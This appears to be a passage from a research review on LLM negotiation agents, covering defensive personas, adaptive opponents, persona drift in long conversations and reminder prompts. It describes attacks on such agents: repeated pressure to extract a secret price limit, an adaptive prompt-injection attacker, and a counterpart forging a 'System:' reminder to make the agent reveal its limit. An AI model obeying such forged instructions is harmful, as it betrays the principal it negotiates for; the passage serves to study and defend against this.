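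Against GPT-5.4, the same persona eliminated nearly all of the seller's sales and raised its share of each remaining sale only slightly, from 0.56 to about 0.61. The paper's main text reports a lower reward for GPT-5.4 here than its appendix does, but using that figure would only raise the seller's average from 0.04 to 0.07.

The persona helped against the trained buyer because the seller was already doing so badly there that it had little to lose. With the persona, a seller would gain about 0.12 in each negotiation with a trained buyer and lose about 0.48 in each negotiation with GPT-5.4, so a seller who meets both would come out ahead only if more than about 80% of buyers were trained.

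A better model protected the seller more than the persona did. When the seller ran on GPT-5.4 with no persona, it closed 75% of its negotiations with the trained buyer, and the buyer's reward fell to 0.41. That left the seller with an average share of 0.34, compared with 0.27 for the unyielding Qwen seller.

Ordinary software also blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stubborn persona would keep a model from breaking its own limit under pressure. Without this software, the seller might have done much worse, particularly when told to beg.

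Liu and colleagues didn't train the buyer against any of the personas, so the results measure how well its skills transferred to a defended seller, not how it would adapt to one. With more training, the buyer might have found an argument that made the unyielding seller give in. Or it might have learned that the seller wouldn't concede and started to accept its prices, as Abreu and Gul's model would suggest. Accepting those prices would have produced more deals and benefited the seller too.

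### Adapting to a live pool of opponents

In August 2026, the GLEE competition let researchers study agents whose opponents could also change. It ranks an agent's payoff in each game against what others earned in the same situation. In its bargaining games, two players divide a sum that loses value each round, and in its negotiation games, they agree on a price.

Srivastava and Aqlan's agent played 117,280 games without using a language model to choose its moves. In bargaining, it based its demands on what other players had earned. Early in a game it aimed for a payoff that only the top 10% had reached, and later it settled for one that three quarters had reached. It used standard bargaining theory, including Rubinstein's formula, mostly to keep its demands and acceptances within sensible bounds.

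Srivastava and Aqlan replayed bargaining games with and without the limits on their agent's demands and acceptances, including those based on the pool. Removing the limits lowered the agent's rating by 274 to 330 points, or 3.4 to 4.1 percentile points on GLEE's scale. Relying on theory alone lowered it far more. But the opponents in these replays mostly repeated their offers from the original games and couldn't respond to a new strategy. When the researchers tested another change in both live games and replays, the effect was about twice as large in the replays.

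Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, tested changes in live games by randomly assigning each game to the old or new policy. Prices learned from the pool raised their agents' negotiation results by 7.1 percentile points over 21,168 games. The gains came mainly from games in which both sides knew each other's limit. When the limits were hidden, as they are in most real negotiations, the learned prices did no better than a fixed concession schedule.

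The pool also changed quickly. Over 18 hours, the same named opponents went from accepting 45% of the agents' nearly equal offers to 33%. Galat and Rizoiu found that their model of the opponents predicted best when the weight of each observation halved every four hours, so that a day-old observation counted 1/64 as much as a new one.

They had also tried a different bargaining model, but it learned while opponents were becoming tougher, and its estimate of the value of rejecting an offer ended up too low. They dropped it because it asked for too little and accepted offers too readily. An agent that relies on old data can become too soft even if nobody tries to exploit it.

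Entrants in a competition probably revise their agents much more often than a hospital or a car dealer would. The falling acceptance rate also doesn't show that opponents were reacting to these particular agents. Still, a principal who tests a prompt once and uses it for a year is assuming that counterparts won't change, and the ones in this pool changed within a day.

Adaptation can also protect an agent. In GLEE's persuasion games, a seller recommends products of varying quality to the same buyer for 20 rounds. When Galat and Rizoiu's agents recommended every product, buyers bought 78% of the time in the first round. By the sixth round, the rate had fallen to 46%, the same as for honest sellers.

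Arnold found that distrust based on such experience was worth keeping. The agent originally gave dishonest sellers another chance, but only 4.2% of the purchases it then made from them were good products, compared with 76.3% of purchases from sellers it trusted. This kind of learning requires repeated dealings, but across the competition agents typically met the same opponent only once or twice, so they could rarely use what they had learned about it.

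### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much of a defensive prompt's benefit remains after the counterpart adapts to it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) measured this for prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in text that a model reads. A hardened prompt cut the attacks' success rate from 0.61 to 0.14, but an attacker who adapted to the prompt raised it to as much as 0.43. Negotiation needs its own test because a defended agent there can also fail by losing good deals.

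The reinforcement-learning study provides most of the setup needed to test this. One seller would have an ordinary prompt, and the other would have the same prompt with a defense added. Researchers would train one buyer against each seller, starting from the same model and using the same number of negotiations. They would then test both trained buyers and an untrained one against each seller, counting every failed negotiation as zero.

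Suppose the defense raises the seller's average share from 0.45 to 0.57 against the untrained buyer. When each seller faces a buyer trained against it, the undefended seller gets 0.15 and the defended seller gets 0.18. The defense would still help, but its gain would shrink from 0.12 to 0.03. Testing only with the buyer trained against the undefended seller would miss this loss, because that buyer could not have learned the defense's weaknesses.

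The experiment should also cover the other degrees of adaptation. One untrained buyer would be told to change tactics whenever an argument failed. Another would get the full defensive prompt and time to plan against it. The trained buyers should also face a reworded version of the prompt. If the defended seller does much better with the new wording, the buyers have learned to exploit the old wording, and principals could protect themselves by changing their prompts regularly.

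The buyers should make true claims as well as false ones. Researchers should run the tests with and without software that blocks sales below the seller's limit. The tests without the software could show whether an adapted buyer can talk the seller below that limit.

If results vary as much as they did for the trained buyer in the original study, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two sellers would take about 700 negotiations with each. Training would take far more. One training run might succeed by luck, so the researchers should repeat it, and three runs against each of the two sellers would take about 184,000 negotiations.

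## Do the instructions hold in a long conversation?

Even if a defensive prompt works equally well on every turn, a counterpart can get past it by repeating the same request. Suppose a seller's agent has a 97% chance of keeping its limit secret each time a buyer presses for it. The chance that it keeps the secret through ten turns of pressing is 0.97^10, or 74%, and through 50 turns it is 22%.

Persona drift is a different problem. A prompted model gradually returns to its default behavior as the conversation grows, so the 97% itself falls.

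### Exposure and drift

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, use a formula that covers both problems. They challenged nine models' correct answers up to eight times in a row and recorded when each model first gave a wrong one. The hazard, h, is the chance that a model gives in on a particular turn if it hasn't done so already. The chance that it is still holding firm after t turns is:

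(1 − h1) × (1 − h2) × … × (1 − ht)

The hazard stays constant with repeated exposure alone but rises with drift. The table compares an agent whose hazard stays at 3% with one whose hazard starts at 3% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per turn.

| Turns | Still firm, constant hazard | Still firm, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 70% |
| 25 | 47% | 34% |
| 50 | 22% | 6% |

Drift this slow is very hard to detect in a short test. If researchers recorded only whether each agent was still firm at the end, they would need about 2,800 ten-turn negotiations per agent to tell the two apart, but only about 70 negotiations per agent if each ran for 50 turns.

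In *MAGPIE*, a secrecy instruction cut the share of private information that GPT-5 revealed over at most ten rounds from 35% to 25%. If GPT-5 revealed a constant share of the remaining private information each round, that share was about 4.2% without the instruction and 2.8% with it. At those rates, it would have revealed 88% after 50 rounds without the instruction and 76% with it, so the instruction would mostly have delayed the leaks. This projection is rough because *MAGPIE* counts hints as leaks and some conversations may have ended early.

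The calculation applies better to keeping a limit secret than to holding a price, because an agent can't take back a limit it has stated, but after conceding $100 too much it can still refuse further concessions in the next round.

### Why a prompt might wear off

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that in 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. That model is now several generations old. The proposed cause was that the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation grows.

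To choose each new word, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a token in the prompt gets w times as much weight as a token in the conversation, then:

prompt's share of attention = w × prompt tokens / (w × prompt tokens + conversation tokens)

If a conversation starts with a 300-token prompt and grows by 100 tokens per turn, and every token gets equal attention weight, the prompt's share of the total weight is 23% after ten turns and 6% after 50. If each prompt token gets five times as much weight as the others, the prompt's share still falls from 60% to 23%. Real models compute many sets of attention weights at once, and some of these may stay concentrated on the prompt, so this calculation shows only why dilution is plausible.

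Dilution would explain why the prompt loses influence, but not how the model behaves instead. The second proposed cause is the model's training as a helpful assistant, which affects every reply regardless of the conversation's length. A negotiator that goes back to acting like a helpful assistant could concede early and answer questions it should avoid.

Dilution probably doesn't explain all the leaks in *MAGPIE*, because its agents could read only the last two rounds of conversation and their own notes.

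### Characters over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of drift. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston and HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues, the user interviewed the character. In others, which they call goal-oriented, the user asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

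They cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and added the same test questions at every cut to measure how the model's answers changed as the conversation grew longer.

The models drifted from their personas in both kinds of dialogue, and faster in the goal-oriented ones. Their answers to a personality test moved away from the character's traits and toward those of the same model without a persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a model with a persona from the same model without one had fallen by 41%. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly. The prompt was still available to the models throughout, since every dialogue fit within their context windows.

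Negotiation could fall somewhere between the two kinds of dialogue. It has a goal, so a hard-bargainer persona might fade quickly, as personas did in the goal-oriented dialogues. But those dialogues jumped between unrelated tasks, most of which had nothing to do with being Gaston, while a negotiation stays on one subject and the persona is relevant to every offer.

Some drift could help the principal. An agent that slowly lost a disagreeable persona, like the one Keluskar and colleagues tested, might start accepting good offers again, though losing a secrecy instruction has no similar benefit.

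### Drift depends on the conversation

Some conversations make models drift more than others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models while the models played 275 characters and while they behaved normally. The researchers used the average difference between the two to measure how close a model is to its default assistant character at any moment.

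They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Drift was slight when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but large when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or asked philosophical questions about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the reply was, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. This suggests that the model's character depends more on the latest message than on how far it had already drifted. If the same is true in negotiation, a counterpart could weaken a persona in a single turn, and the next message could restore it.

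These results apply only indirectly to a hard bargainer. The models had no system prompt, and they drifted away from the assistant character, while a tough negotiator that softened would be drifting toward it. Requests for small, well-defined tasks kept the models close to that character. "Could you do $13,000?" looks more like such a request than like therapy, so ordinary haggling might pull a tough persona back toward helpfulness.

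Lu and colleagues also limited drift by adjusting the model's internal activity when it moved too far from the assistant character. This cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' abilities. But it would also keep a tough negotiator close to the assistant-like manner its principal wants it to avoid. People who use a model through an API also usually can't adjust its internal activity.

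Ko and Geiping studied pairs of models debating controversial topics for 20 turns. They told one model to support a proposal and the other to oppose it, and gave both of them reasons. This resembles negotiation more closely, because each model had an assigned position and an opponent.

Each model tended to end up in a characteristic style, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. When two different models were paired, each also shifted toward the other's style. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way.

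The models also answered a questionnaire about their position after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were on, and some GPT models told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 kept a strong position throughout, even as its messages came to resemble its partners'. A negotiator could start to sound friendlier without lowering its demands. The models had nothing to lose by softening in these debates, so their answers don't show what they would have done with a principal's money.

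### Reminding the model

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repeating a prompt to counter fading, using 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of ADHD who was telling a friend about school. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed those symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

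A short reminder told the model to remember its persona, and a full reminder repeated the entire persona prompt. For a tailored reminder, another model read the latest messages and ratings and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. The researchers sent reminders either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved too far from its starting point.

| Reminder | When sent | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
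|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after turn eight, when reminders could first have an effect. Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule (p = 0.77). The full reminder worked better than the short one (p = 0.008).

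The effect of the reminders also wore off quickly. With full reminders on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over the four-turn intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over those that didn't. Each reminder stayed in the model's context for only one reply.

The tailored reminder's advantage is harder to interpret. The model that wrote it was given the same ratings the researchers used to measure success, so the reminder may have raised the ratings without helping the student stay in character. Part of the decline without reminders may also be normal in a conversation, since a student who has already described losing their homework has little reason to bring it up again.

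### What reminders would cost a negotiator

Leins and colleagues didn't measure the cost of their reminders. At $5 per million tokens, repeating a 300-token defensive prompt before each of 50 replies would add only 7.5 cents if the software deletes each copy after the reply. If the copies stay in the conversation, the model processes all the accumulated copies for each reply, and the added cost rises to about $1.91.

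Tailored reminders would take more computation. The ratings alone took 28 judge responses per conversation, twice as many as the student's 14 replies. A negotiator could avoid most of this judging, because software can calculate concessions from the offers. A reminder to a seller's agent might read, "You have come down $900 in three rounds and the buyer has moved $100. Stay at $14,100." The freight study, *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, gave its language-model buyer a simpler reminder, showing the round number and the number of rounds left before each of the seller's messages.

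Reminders could cost far more in lost deals than in tokens. Li and Shi's scaffold more than halved one small model's closing rate, and reminders would also reinforce that caution. Repeating "hold firm" just before the deadline could lead the agent to reject an offer it should accept. A better reminder would become less strict as the deadline approached.

Reminders also create a security problem. Leins and colleagues delivered theirs as user messages that began with "System:". In many negotiation setups, the counterpart's messages also reach the model as user messages, so a counterpart could write a fake reminder telling the agent to reveal its limit. The principal's software should send reminders through a channel the counterpart can't use. It should also leave the limit out of them, so the number doesn't appear right beside the counterpart's latest question.

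Reminders can do little about repeated exposure. The agent from the first example would have to refuse with 99.4% probability on each turn to have a 74% chance of keeping its secret through 50 turns, and it did not perform that well even before any drift. Ending the negotiation earlier would help more, as would software that blocks any message stating the limit.

### Most negotiation tests are too short

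The main negotiation benchmarks run for about ten turns at most. Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench and the benchmark by Bergemann and colleagues both allow ten rounds, and Liu and colleagues allow six. The house negotiations that Shah and colleagues studied typically ended after five or six turns. The claim that a tough negotiator softens over a long conversation is therefore mostly inferred from studies of models playing students, fictional characters and debaters.

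The freight study comes closest to direct evidence. Its prompted hardliners reached a deal in 52.9% of negotiations, compared with 4.4% for the programmed ones. The prompted models opened as high as instructed, so they followed the prompt at the start and softened only later. This may not be drift, because the instruction to walk away applied only from round eight, and the models might have ignored it just as often had it applied from round one.

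Another of the study's personas, the "deadline exploiter", had the opposite problem. It was supposed to concede almost nothing until round seven and then concede quickly. The programmed version always reached a deal, but the prompted version did so only 71.6% of the time. If models simply drifted toward being agreeable, the prompted version should have become easier to deal with. Models may have trouble following any plan that changes partway through.

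In the same study, a language-model buyer made an offer worse than its previous one 2.64 times per negotiation on average. Its prompt told it to concede gradually but didn't forbid retracting an offer. This suggests that a model can bargain erratically within ten rounds, before a long conversation could dilute its instructions. A program that calculates the offers would prevent both erratic and drifting prices, although the model could still reveal secrets in its messages.

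A persona can also hold for a short time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the unyielding seller rarely gave in to GPT-5.4 within six rounds.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* measures concessions turn by turn in negotiations that can last more than 30 turns. But its agents had no defensive prompt, and they received their instructions again on every turn, so the experiment would not reveal drift that such reminders prevent.

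### Measuring drift turn by turn

No published study seems to plot concessions or disclosures by turn under a defensive prompt. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, offer a template from outside negotiation. They gave models a version of the marshmallow test, in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. In 84,540 runs with eight models, about one agent in six took the small reward.

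Bogdanov and colleagues recorded whether and when each agent gave in. Agents that failed in the first six steps most often cited impulse or craving. Those that failed in the last six more often weighed costs and benefits, and about 20% of them cited fatigue or boredom, although a language model doesn't get tired. These explanations may not be the real cause, but they suggest that early and late failures can look different in the agent's reasoning.

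Their statistical model estimates how each experimental condition changes the hazard. To test for drift in a negotiator, researchers could add a term for whether the effect of a defensive prompt changes over time:

log-odds of giving in on turn t = a(t) + b × D + c × D × t

Here D is 1 for a defended agent and 0 for an undefended one, and a(t) covers anything that makes a turn harder for both kinds of agent, such as an approaching deadline. b is negative if the prompt helps at first, and c is positive if that help fades.

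But agents that give in early drop out of the data, which can hide drift. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of giving in on each turn in half of its negotiations, and a 1% chance in the other half. The average chance starts at 3%, but after 50 turns most of the negotiations still running are the 1% ones, and the average among them all has fallen to about 1.5%. The agent seems to have become firmer, though it hasn't changed. Li and colleagues found that conversations that had covered more varied prompts were less likely to fail. They attribute this to models adapting, but this kind of selection could also explain it.

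The method from *Persistent Personas?* avoids the problem. Researchers would prepare haggling conversations of several lengths, all without a leak, and end each with the same question, such as "What's the lowest she would take?" They would then compare how often defended and undefended agents reveal the limit at each length. If the defended agent's hazard rises from 3% on the first turn to 7.9% on the fiftieth, as in the drifting example, about 330 replies at each length would be enough to detect the increase.

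The same conversations could end with an unreasonable offer, a false claim, a true claim or a legitimate request from the principal. This would show whether firmness, selective distrust and secrecy fade at different rates, and whether the agent becomes less likely to refuse things it should grant.

Researchers would also need to run complete negotiations to measure the final price and the number of lost deals. The counterpart should apply the same pressure throughout, because changes in its behavior could be mistaken for drift in the agent. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues already has a suitable counterpart. A program decides its every action and price, and a language model only writes the messages.

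Disclosures should include what the offers reveal about an agent's limit. Rani notes that the number of rounds and even response times can also give information about it. After every turn, a separate program could estimate the limit from the offers so far, and researchers could plot how its error shrinks. A long negotiation gives that program more offers, so the limit could become easier to guess even if the agent keeps following its instructions.

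Finally, the researchers could replace the earlier haggling with unrelated text of the same length. If the agent still revealed its limit just as often, dilution would be the likely cause. If it did so only after real haggling, the counterpart's messages would be more likely, and a longer or more forceful system prompt might not help much.
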